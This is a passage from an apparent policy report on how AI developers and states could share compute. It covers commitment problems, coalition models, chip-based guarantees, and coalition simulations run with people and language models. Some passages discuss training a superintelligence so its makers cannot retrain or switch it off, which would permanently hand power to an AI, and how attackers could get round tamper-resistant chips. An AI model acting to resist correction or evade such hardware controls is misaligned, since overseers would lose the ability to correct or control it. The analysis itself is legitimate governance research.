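Counting the parents' machines raises Google's index from 30 to 50 per cent and leaves SpaceXAI's at zero. If Anthropic then had 1 per cent less compute, its index would fall by more than half, because it and Google would lose the bare majority they hold together in the middle column. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute is uncertain by far more than 1 per cent, so nobody could tell which column was right.

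Revenue can also be summed across partners, and it may be a reasonable weight when they have to pay for a joint project. But most of Google's revenue comes from businesses other than its AI laboratory, which raises the same problem. The sum also counts some money twice, because when Anthropic pays Google for compute with money from its customers, the same dollars appear in both companies' revenue.

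For states, how compute is counted can matter more than years of construction. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, that gives China 39 per cent of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31 per cent. If the other countries voted their remaining 30 per cent as a single bloc, any two of the three could win, and each would have an index of 1/3. If the United States instead held the 72 per cent that customs records suggest, it could win alone and would have an index of 1.

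The customs data are more convincing as a measure of advanced AI compute. They put China's share of chips at only 18 per cent, even when every chip counts equally. But Chinese negotiators could cite an official source for a very different figure, and a voting rule based on compute would give both governments a strong reason to argue over the method.

A national total can also overstate what a country could use for one large training run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a joint project needs many chips working closely together, the size of the largest connected cluster is a better weight than the national total. The total is more appropriate for a project that can spread its work over many sites, such as serving a finished model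 to customers.

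## Can a party that is growing stronger bind itself to share?

Even if the parties agreed on how to measure compute, a party that expected to have much more of it next year would struggle to make a believable promise today. It could offer its partners a share of its future gains, but they would know when they signed that it could give them less than it promised once it grew stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

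The idea comes from research on war. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching one. Sometimes each side hides its strength or bluffs about it. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other well. Even when both sides are fully informed, a deal can fail if one cannot trust the other to keep it.

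Companies and allied governments can face the same problem without going to war. They can use other costly means to force a decision while they still have the advantage, such as withholding chips, cancelling a lease or imposing export controls.

### A promise that A cannot trust

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow. A is strong now, but B is growing and will be able to secure 90 of tomorrow's 100. If A forces a confrontation today, it has a 0.7 probability of winning both sums but loses 20 whatever the outcome, so it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. B can expect 0.3 × 200 = 60.

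If A forces a confrontation now, A expects 120 and B expects 60, out of 200 available. A settlement of 130 for A and 70 for B would leave each of them 10 better off. But B can give A at most 100 today, so it would have to promise another 30 tomorrow. By then B can take 90 and leave A with 10. Waiting is worth at most 110 to A, so A forces a confrontation to get the 120 it expects.

Powell's condition for this kind of breakdown is

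δM_B(t + 1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

M is what a party can guarantee itself by forcing the issue at a given time, and V is the value of everything the parties have to divide from now on. The discount factor δ measures how much they value a gain tomorrow compared with the same gain today, and equals 1 in the example. The left side is the growth in B's power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each party has received as much as it could get by force. Powell applies the condition to an endless series of periods, but the reasoning is the same for two:

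| A's chance of winning today | A expects from forcing the issue | A gets at most by waiting | Growth in B's power | Bargaining surplus | Does A break the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 20 | No |
| 0.65 | 110 | 110 | 20 | 20 | A is indifferent |
| 0.7 | 120 | 110 | 30 | 20 | Yes |

Growth breaks a deal only if it is large compared with what the parties would waste by fighting. In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction d of the total value. Very patient states then fight if one of them expects its chance of winning to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If fighting destroys a fifth of the value, this threshold is 25 percentage points.

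The power shift in this model is permanent. Superintelligence might cause such a shift, but a seven-week lead in model quality would not. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state could avoid this risk only if its rivals failed to see what was at stake, did not know about its project, or thought they could win the race themselves. They do not defend their assumption that the first state to develop superintelligence would suddenly gain a decisive military advantage, because the case for racing rests on it too. If military capabilities improved gradually, rivals could keep up and would have less reason to attack.

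### How distrust can protect a small party

When parties A and B cannot commit to sharing with each other, party C can benefit. In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled coalitions whose members cannot make binding promises not to expel one another. Any group with more than a fixed fraction of the coalition's total weight can expel the rest. Expelled parties lose their weight and get nothing, while those that stay divide the prize in proportion to their weight. The remaining members can then expel someone else by the same rule.

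Each party looks ahead before it helps to expel another. In the model, a coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing group within it is strong enough to expel the other members. A single party is always self-enforcing. If several self-enforcing groups could expel everyone else, the one with the least total weight does so, because its members get the largest shares. If no self-enforcing group can, everyone stays.

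With weights of 5, 4 and 3, the possible pairs are:

| Pair | If expulsion takes more than half the weight | If it takes more than 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Can expel C, but A would then expel B | Can expel C, and A's 56 per cent of the pair's weight is too little to expel B |
| A and C | Can expel B, but A would then expel C | Can expel B, but A would then expel C |
| B and C | Can expel A, but B would then expel C | Cannot expel A |
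| Who remains? | All three | A and B |

Under simple majority, C is safe because B, the weaker of the other two, knows that A could expel it next and so won't help A expel C. If expulsion requires 60 per cent, A and B can safely expel C, because A could not then expel B. But if A grows from 5 units to 6.1, it has 60.4 per cent of the pair's 10.1 units and could expel B once C is gone. B then needs C to stay, so C is safe again until A has more than 10.5 units and can expel both of the others at once.

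C is in danger under simple majority if A and B are exactly equal. With weights of 4, 4 and 3, A and B can safely expel C because neither could then expel the other. Caplow predicted the opposite because in his theory each strong party wants to control the other, whereas here each wants a partner that cannot expel it.

A very strong party can also suffer from being unable to bind itself. Suppose D, with 10 units, joins A, B and C under simple majority. D has less than half of the 22 units, but it could expel every partner from any smaller coalition it belonged to. A, B and C have 12 units together, and none of them could expel the other two, so they expel D. If D first cut its holding to 3.5 units, B, C and D would be the self-enforcing winning coalition with the fewest units, and they would expel A instead.

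The model fits a shared data centre better than countries with their own machines. If B kept its 4 units after A expelled it, B could join C and outweigh A, which might deter A from expelling B. A and B would then have less to fear from each other and could exclude C more safely. The parties also have to care enough about the future. A government facing an election might accept a larger share this year despite the risk of being expelled next.

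C's protection also depends on A being unable to make B a binding promise. If A could guarantee B's place, the two could exclude C even under simple majority rule, so solving the commitment problem for two parties can leave a third with nothing.

### What could replace trust?

In the first example, A would get 110 by waiting and 120 by force, so B doesn't have to be completely trustworthy for A to wait. A would wait if something guaranteed it more than 20 tomorrow instead of 10, or if using force reduced its payoff by more than 30 instead of 20.

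Verification is enough to sustain restraint if each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race whatever the other did. They argue that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI and that such a project would be separate from the wider economy, two conditions that have made verification easier in the past. Both conditions seem doubtful for frontier models, because developers sell them and can use the same chips to train them and to serve customers.

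Verification also does not help if the problem is what B will want once it is stronger. In the example, A forces a confrontation now because it knows exactly what B will do tomorrow. Verification helps only if A can still respond when B breaks its promise, for instance by withdrawing benefits that only members receive.

Hosting data centres gives a partner an asset to hold if the other side breaks its promise. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. It argues that having machines abroad would also strengthen developers in disputes with their own government. Suppose A could keep a data centre worth 15 if B broke its promise. A would then have 25 tomorrow and would wait. But if half of the data centre's value depended on new models from B, A could count on only 17.5 and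 would still force the issue rather than wait. Hosting data centres also would not have exempted a country from the American order of June 2026, which covered foreign users anywhere in the world.

Forethought also discusses a much harsher guarantee for a later stage. Allies that supply chips to the United States could demand the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access to AI. In the example, B gains 20 by paying A 10 tomorrow instead of the promised 30, so the threat of a loss above 20 would be enough to make B keep its promise. But A would have difficulty making B believe the threat, because by the time A had a reason to act, B would be stronger and able to retaliate, and A would gain nothing from the destruction itself.

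Such a switch could even cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. Powell shows that an advantage from striking first works like a shift in power, because a party that keeps negotiating lets the other strike first. If fighting destroys a fifth of the value in dispute, very patient parties cannot settle when striking first instead of second raises a party's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

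Staged delivery relies on keeping each shift in power small. Powell examines another model by Fearon, in which states bargain over territory that helps them win wars. Every concession makes the recipient stronger and leads to further demands. Deliveries of chips can have the same effect. Fearon found that the states never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. War can follow when power jumps, such as when a state gains a mountain pass. If fighting destroys a fixed fraction d of the value, it is certain only if the jump in the chance of winning is at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when a fifth is lost. A supplier whose chips would raise a partner's chance of winning by 30 points could therefore split them into three shipments worth 10 points each.

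Staged delivery can prevent a fight without protecting the supplier from loss. In Fearon's model, the conceding state never gets more than it could have got by fighting, and it may have to keep conceding. Splitting the shipments also helps little if the partner needs all the chips to start a large training run, because most of the change in power would come with the last shipment.

Scheduled renegotiation keeps terms from outlasting the conditions that made them acceptable. It suits partners who are unsure which of them will grow stronger. If they already know that B will, new talks let B claim its 90 without breaking any rules. To prevent this, A would need a guaranteed minimum that the talks could not change and B could not ignore.

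The most speculative idea is to build the promise into the AI itself. Forethought suggests middle powers demand that developers train superintelligence to refuse to help the United States overpower them, or to keep their access equal. The United States could still grow richer than its allies, so it might give up little by agreeing. But Forethought also notes that the promise might not bind the United States, because its government could retrain the system, switch it off, build a stronger one or destroy the data centres it ran on. Preventing all of these would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI. Inspectors would have to judge who would win if people tried to take that power back, which is much harder than checking how developers trained the model. Forethought therefore expects any such handover to be gradual, and warns that middle powers will lose leverage the longer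 they wait to ask for it.

### Hardware that limits its own use

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a proposed technology that would build commitments into AI chips. Each chip would have a guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block computations that broke agreed rules. For example, it might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks.

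In an agreement based on verification, the parties use chips to show that they are complying, and respond to violations by other means. In an agreement based on rules, the chips enforce the rules themselves and accept changes only if all or most of the parties have signed them cryptographically. A state that can make its own chips could still leave by producing ordinary chips again, but this would take time, and the others could react. The hardware would turn a sudden shift in power into a slower one, which is less likely to break a deal under Powell's condition.

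The same hardware could allow a form of model access between an online service and published weights. A developer could send a model to a partner's chips, where the partner could use it privately but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The developer could not take the model back. Aarne and Petrie think it more likely, though, that other pressures would be needed to make states share their models in the first place.

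Attackers might still get round the system. Aarne and Petrie suggest physically testing about one finished device in a thousand, which would have only a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. A single compromised device may be enough to steal a model. They also propose tracking chips and overseeing factories. The rules have a more basic limit, which is that a chip cannot detect what someone later does with a result, and this often determines whether the computation is harmful.

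### When would a defector gain?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two equally placed states would keep an agreement of this kind. If either side breaks it and the other finds out, both race until one wins or a catastrophe harms both. The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

U(W) is the value of winning the race, measured against a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. In their main example, winning is worth at most 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. The agreement then holds as long as the defector's chance of winning stays below 0.74. Other values give different limits:

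| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Defector's chance of winning must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |

Both main inputs are judgements. The 1.5 is a compromise, since winning might be worth 2 to 10 to states that value every additional resource equally, but less to states that care little about gaining more than they have. The 10 per cent is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. Aarne and Petrie double this because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous and could also cause smaller catastrophes, such as a war between great powers.

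The model also gives losing the race a value of 0, the same as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that defection would be more tempting if losing were better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the limit in their main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

They also claim that the agreement holds regardless of the defector's chance of winning if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal when winning is worth 2, and the gap between them widens as winning becomes more valuable. If winning were worth 4 and the risk of catastrophe were 30 per cent, the agreement would be stable by their threshold, even though a defector certain to win any race that avoided catastrophe could expect 2.8 from defecting and only 1 from keeping to the agreement.

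A state that is already ahead may not want to sign an agreement. In the main example, racing has an expected value of 1.08 for a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning, slightly more than the agreement offers. That state would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at 17 per cent or more, or if the weaker state made concessions that increased the agreement's value to the leader by more than 8 per cent. If the leader kept growing stronger under the agreement, it might ask for more concessions later.

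The type of agreement affects how large a lead a defector could build. If chips only verify compliance, the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a violation, which keeps the defector's chance of winning closer to 0.5. But both sides then have unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. Chips that enforce the limits prevent such a race, unless one state secretly finds a flaw that lets it escape while its rival remains bound. Verification therefore looks more stable if a defector would need a long time to gain an advantage, while enforcement may be safer if even a brief violation could be decisive.

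### What changes with three parties?

The condition covers only one party defecting alone. In an invented example with three parties, A would have a 50 per cent chance of winning if it defected alone. With the other numbers as in the main example, A would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.68 and keep the agreement. But if A and B defected together, they might have a 90 per cent chance of defeating C. Even if a shared victory were worth only 1.3 to each, both would expect 1.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.05 and leave.

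If A and B excluded C, they would still have to trust each other afterwards. If B expected A to turn on it next, as in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, B would be safer keeping C in the agreement. C would lose this protection if A and B had hardware that let them verify each other's promises but that C could not use. C is better off if such hardware binds all three parties or if A and B cannot rely on it either.

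Binding all three parties raises the question of who controls the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules should expire, so that every chip has to install the latest version. But if the parties could not agree on an update, all the chips might lock down. The parties could let a majority extend the old rules, but any two of the three could then refuse and make demands of the third. This threat would be strongest if those two had secretly found a way to keep their own chips running. Letting any one party extend the rules would prevent this blackmail, but a party could then publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centres.

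Chips could also revert to basic rules that always allowed small computations. This would limit what two parties could do to the third, but Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be difficult to build at first. They also doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

Even the design of the chips could leave a third party dependent on the other two. If two blocs did not trust each other, each could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then exploit a hidden weakness in its own processor without the other's cooperation. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device, but only as long as the blocs did not collude. If they later united against that country, both guarantee processors in its chips would be ones its opponents had supplied.

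C could ask for rules that can be loosened but never tightened. A and B then could not use an update to impose new limits on C's chips. But they also could not make C repair a security flaw, or tighten the rules if AI turned out more dangerous than they thought when they signed.

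## What do experiments and simulations show about who is left out?

The theories in the earlier sections disagree about which of three parties is left out, because they make different assumptions about how parties choose partners and divide the proceeds. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on people, learning programs and language models. They have learned more about when two parties will unite against a third than about which party will be left out, because few of the studies varied the players' strength.

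### Equal shares among equal players

In 1954, Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering published a small experiment on several games with more than two players. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they paid participants in proportion to their winnings. In some games they also hid opponents' identities and allowed only a few kinds of offer. The results gave mixed support to game theory, but clearly showed that players in identical positions often agreed on equal divisions.

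This habit of sharing equally could end the bidding in the data centre vote, where any two of the three owners can take the whole prize of 120. If all three see 40 each as the natural split, nobody has to outbid anyone. But C gets nothing if A and B share equally only between themselves and take 60 each.

Kalisch and his colleagues thought the players saw equal shares as fair. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1957 that people who need to agree look for an outcome that stands out to everyone. In one of his hypothetical problems, three people labelled A, B and C each tried to write the three letters in the same order as the others. Alphabetical order is an obvious choice, although it puts C last. If Schelling is right, unequal developers might settle on shares in proportion to their compute, because that rule is as easy to recognise as equal shares are among equals. If fairness is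 the reason, a small developer has a better chance of getting more than its proportional share.

Kalisch and his colleagues advised future experimenters not to keep the same players together, because players who stay together tend to treat a series of games as one long game. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran into this problem in 1950, when they had two people play the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma 100 times for pennies. Standard theory predicted that one player would earn nothing in total and the other 50 cents. Roth reports that they earned 40 and 65 cents, while they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar by cooperating throughout. Nash objected that each player could reward or punish the other's earlier moves, so the 100 rounds were not separate tests. AI developers also face the same few rivals repeatedly, so this supposed flaw makes the experiment resemble their situation.

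The advice to use unequal players matters more here, because Kalisch and his colleagues wanted games with no obviously fair division, and most bargaining over compute has none. Under Gamson's theory, which he found consistent with Vinacke and Arkoff's experiments, a coalition can exclude the strongest party instead of the smallest. But people who risk only a little money in a laboratory may accept a bad deal, or reject a good one, more readily than a company that could lose its place in the market.

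### Two against one

Learning programs have no sense of fairness unless someone builds one in, so they can show what self-interest alone produces. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that learn by trial and error to increase their own reward. In the main game, three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

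Giving a chip to another player only helps a rival, so a selfish player discards its chips. If all three do this, they tie and get 1/3 each. Two players who trusted each other enough to exchange chips would finish ahead of the third and get 1/2 each, but each would do even better by accepting the other's chips and giving none back. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma.

They changed what the players could promise one another:

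| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| No contracts | All three throw their chips away and get 1/3 each |
| No contracts, but one player always copies another's gifts | Those two get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing |
| Two players can make binding contracts | Those two get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing |
| All three can make binding contracts | The players compete to be in the winning pair |
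| All three can make contracts and pay a penalty for breaking them | After much training, two get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing |

These results support the earlier argument that distrust between A and B can protect C, and here the protection does not depend on foresight. C was protected because the programs failed to find an exchange that both had to begin at about the same time, not because they predicted that a partner might betray them.

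Which players can make contracts matters as much as whether any of them can. The prize is always 1, so the three players' average reward is always 1/3. If all three can make contracts and each is equally likely to be left out, contracts make their rewards less certain but do not lower the average. If only two can make contracts, the third loses every time. In the earlier example, C would face the same danger if only A and B had hardware for verifying each other's promises.

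Penalties alone did not produce alliances. Players lost 1 if they signed a contract and did not do what they had promised within six time steps. Early in training they acted almost at random, so they often broke their contracts and would have learned never to sign any. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues made the players offer randomly chosen contracts some of the time, until they had learned to keep their promises. Even with this help, players facing penalties exchanged fewer chips than players with binding contracts.

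Players who fail to form an alliance do not always get equal shares. In a simpler game, three players each choose one of two actions, and a player whose choice differs from the other two wins everything. Suppose the third player always makes the same choice. The other two could each copy it three-quarters of the time and win 3/8 of the prize each on average. But whatever the other does, each does at least as well by choosing differently from the third player as by copying it. Both programs learned to choose differently, so the third player was the odd one out and won everything.

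Hughes and colleagues also generated 1,000 three-player games with random payoffs and found an alliance dilemma in 54 per cent of them. The figure counts every game in which at least one of 11 fixed strategies for the third player created a dilemma for the other two, so a dilemma would arise less often in actual play. The study explains why a pair might form against a third party, but because all the players were equally strong, it cannot show whether the pair would exclude the weakest or the strongest.

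### Do language models find stable coalitions?

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tests whether discussing a coalition's merits before joining it leads language models to form stable groups. Its six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. In each round, one agent could move to another team or work alone. A session ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

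The researchers ran 2,400 sessions, 400 for each of six methods. When they only asked the agents which team they preferred, 41.8 per cent of sessions ended in a stable grouping. General instructions to reason step by step raised the figure to 58.4 per cent, and instructions to compare the members' skills, the value of each team and the cost of coordination raised it to 73.2 per cent. Random assignment produced a stable grouping in 28.3 per cent of sessions.

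These percentages measure how settled the agents' stated preferences were, not whether the agents had found their best partners. In the paper's formula, a team's value is based on its members' best score in each subject, minus a coordination penalty that rises quickly with team size, and the members share the result equally. With the paper's scores, an agent working alone would get between 0.51 and 0.57, while each member of the best possible pair would get 0.19. Every agent should therefore have preferred to work alone, yet the paper describes a session in which an agent joined a team of two and the grouping became stable.

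The paper attributes most of the improvement to consistency, measured by whether an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again, so a coalition of language models may hold together because its members keep repeating a mistake. The equal split prevents the bargaining that matters most to a small party, since an agent cannot accept a smaller share to join a team or offer a larger one to break up a rival pair.

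### Governments and companies in a tabletop exercise

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise about a race to develop advanced AI. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

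The teams typically formed two national blocs. Players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together, although nobody had told them to and the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. The American bloc was looser. Its companies often wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation, and they acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. When the American side formed a public–private partnership late in the game, the companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI.

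Agreements between the blocs were rare and fragile. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply. The more effort the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat, but usually at least one team with substantial research resources defected anyway. In quite a few games without such an agreement, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first, as Powell's theory of preventive war would predict.

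The standard version of the exercise leaves out third parties, so it provides little evidence about them. In early, less structured games, the facilitators added other teams. Those that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern its development had few useful actions and tended to have little effect on the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as a sign that adding more parties might make little difference in reality either. That conclusion applies better to a country with no AI assets than to a middle power that makes chips or hosts data centres.

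Taiwan is the clearest example of a party left out, because it had no team of its own and nobody could use its control over chips to bargain with either side. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for Chinese action against the island, and China used force to take over TSMC's factories. An exercise that doesn't let the most important supplier negotiate will tend to underestimate what a third party could achieve.

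Other features of the game also favour two blocs. Facilitators made it harder for the American government to nationalise a company than for the Chinese government, and they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The study uses the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe blocs as typical without counting them. At least 21 of the games took place in Britain and none of the listed locations is in China, so the unity of the Chinese teams may partly reflect what Western players expect of China.

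### Coercion within an alliance

A party's own allies can also leave it out. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) used eight language models to simulate the dispute over Greenland, which the United States wants to acquire from Denmark. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an international institution, applying economic pressure or conceding.

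The study treats resistance to bullying by the strongest ally as a free-rider problem. In an invented example, resistance requires contributions totaling 12, split equally among the allies that take part, and each ally would contribute up to 3 to protect the rule against bullying. Each will therefore act only if it expects at least three others to join. In the version Adl and Williams propose, allies that stay silent while others resist also suffer some reputational damage, which makes joining more attractive as the group grows.

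Their simulation does not test this threshold properly, because a single player represents NATO. It shows instead how often the players chose what Adl and Williams call escalation, which includes military threats, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave the alliance:

| Version of the scenario | Share of actions that were escalatory |
|---|---|
| No special emphasis | 10.7% |
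| Emphasis on possible American coercion | 28.6% |
| Emphasis on international law and Greenland's right to decide | 10.9% |
| Russia not instructed to act as a spoiler | 22.2% |
| Russia instructed to act as a spoiler | 16.1% |

All eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, but the figures combine all six roles, so they do not separate American threats from Danish resistance to them. Adl and Williams also conclude that legal language strongly reduces escalation, but the escalation rate with legal language was no lower than with no special emphasis. To show that law restrains players who expect coercion, they would need to compare coercion prompts with and without legal language.

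Adl and Williams had predicted that a spoiler would weaken the alliance and cause more escalation, but the result for Russia was the opposite. They suggest that a visible troublemaker may have encouraged the others to show restraint. A common rival can hold a coalition together in a similar way, but the models may also have responded to the wording of Russia's instructions.

A more serious problem is that many of the games did not involve the models. Adl and Williams classify only 2,185 of the 3,615 archived games as containing real model responses. They attribute 1,160 to a stand-in program and list the other 270 as being of uncertain origin. They restrict their main conclusions to games in English, but the number of actions they analyse matches the total for all 2,572 English games, including 317 from the stand-in program and 70 of uncertain origin. About 15 per cent of the main sample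 may therefore not be evidence of how language models behave.

The choice of model would greatly affect the results even with clean data. Claude Opus 4.7 escalated in 8.4 per cent of its actions and Kimi K2.6 in 31.7 per cent, and there is no real outcome to check either figure against. A government using such a simulation to predict its allies' behaviour could get a very different answer by changing the model or the prompt.

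In the rarest outcome, which is also the most relevant to a weak party, the United States obtained concessions from Denmark or Greenland without any escalation against them. This happened in 1.9 per cent of the games that passed a stricter quality check, and only three of the eight models achieved it. DeepSeek V3.2 did so most often, by having the United States deal entirely with Denmark, so having its own player in every game did not guarantee Greenland a part in the bargaining over its future.

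## What can middle powers do between an American and a Chinese bloc?

A middle power can ally with one superpower, build AI jointly with other middle powers, keep its systems easy to move between suppliers, or join a coalition that tries to restrain both superpowers. Governments can combine these strategies. India, for example, has signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration but also belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies in which China is promoting its own AI platform.

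### Joining the American side

A country that aligns with a bloc may get advanced AI sooner and more cheaply than one that tries to build its own. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes aligning with one as a strategic choice and cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that did so from a position of strength. The Emirates were the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of very large data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give them a narrow lead as a place to build data centres, but a long Gulf war could end that lead and weaken their position.

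Pax Silica is the main American offer to allies. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the initiative had 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

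Pax Silica's members promise one another very little. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, they say they intend to cooperate on screening investments, protecting sensitive technologies and countering unfair trade practices. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration includes no chip quantities, no voting rights and no remedy for a member that loses access. *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a separate document published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is similarly loose. Its signatories support regulation that favours growth, intend to work together to widen access to compute, and will explore exporting AI technology jointly.

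The wording matters to a country that also wants to use Chinese technology. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* gives a stricter version, in which members seek to build "only" trusted networks, free from control by countries or entities of concern. The Australian text omits both conditions.

The European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed the declaration to join the American Pax Silica initiative on 23 June 2026, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had then been in force for eleven days and would last another week. In The National's report on the restrictions, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), a State Department representative said that American dominance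 and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding. Members therefore had no reason to think that signing would exempt them from such restrictions.

The two sides also described the initiative differently. The European Commission said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation would contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. But Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, presented it as an alternative to a United Nations compact that emphasises digital sovereignty. He thinks that idea can lead countries to duplicate one another's investments.

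infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026), an article from the French outlet Mediapart, calls membership an advanced form of vassalage. This overstates what the EU signed, since the article itself describes the declaration as non-binding. Europe gave up little by signing, but it also gained no right to the models it had just lost. Its most tangible benefits so far are practical ones, such as Pax Pass, a planned scheme to speed up shipments of AI hardware through Panama.

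### What if the ally wins the race?

Siding with the United States or China is a much larger gamble for a middle power if one country might develop superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage over all the others. Some writers call this gamble the Vassal's Wager. It succeeds only if the middle power's ally wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war with the rival it is about to overtake, and then respects the sovereignty of partners that can no longer resist it.

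Suppose the ally has a 70 per cent chance of winning, an 85 per cent chance of keeping control, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war and a 70 per cent chance of respecting its partners afterwards, each given that the earlier steps go well. A bet on the ally then succeeds only about a third of the time, because all four things must happen. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a bet that depends on several likely outcomes can still be likely to fail.

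A loss of control or a great-power war would harm neutral countries too, so these dangers are reasons for any country to oppose the race, not reasons to prefer neutrality. The choice between alignment and neutrality depends on how differently the winner would treat its allies, neutral countries and the loser's allies. An ally's promise to share is hard to trust for the reason Powell gives: the ally would have to keep it after becoming strong enough to break it.

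According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi Jinping has offered to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities and proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI and a shared cloud platform. If a country later quarrelled with Beijing, it could keep using any open models it had already downloaded, but it could lose access to the cloud platform.

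### Building a model together

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues expect any middle power acting alone to stay behind the frontier, so their Oxford blueprint proposes that several of them pool their compute, talent and data. Together, the countries may have enough compute for a training run that is too large for any one of them.

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues for a less ambitious kind of cooperation, in which countries form partnerships around complementary strengths instead of pursuing an independence they cannot attain. This avoids the hardest problem, the size of the compute gap with the United States. Epoch AI's customs-based shares imply that even if every country except the United States and China pooled all the compute on their territory, they would have only a quarter as much as the United States.

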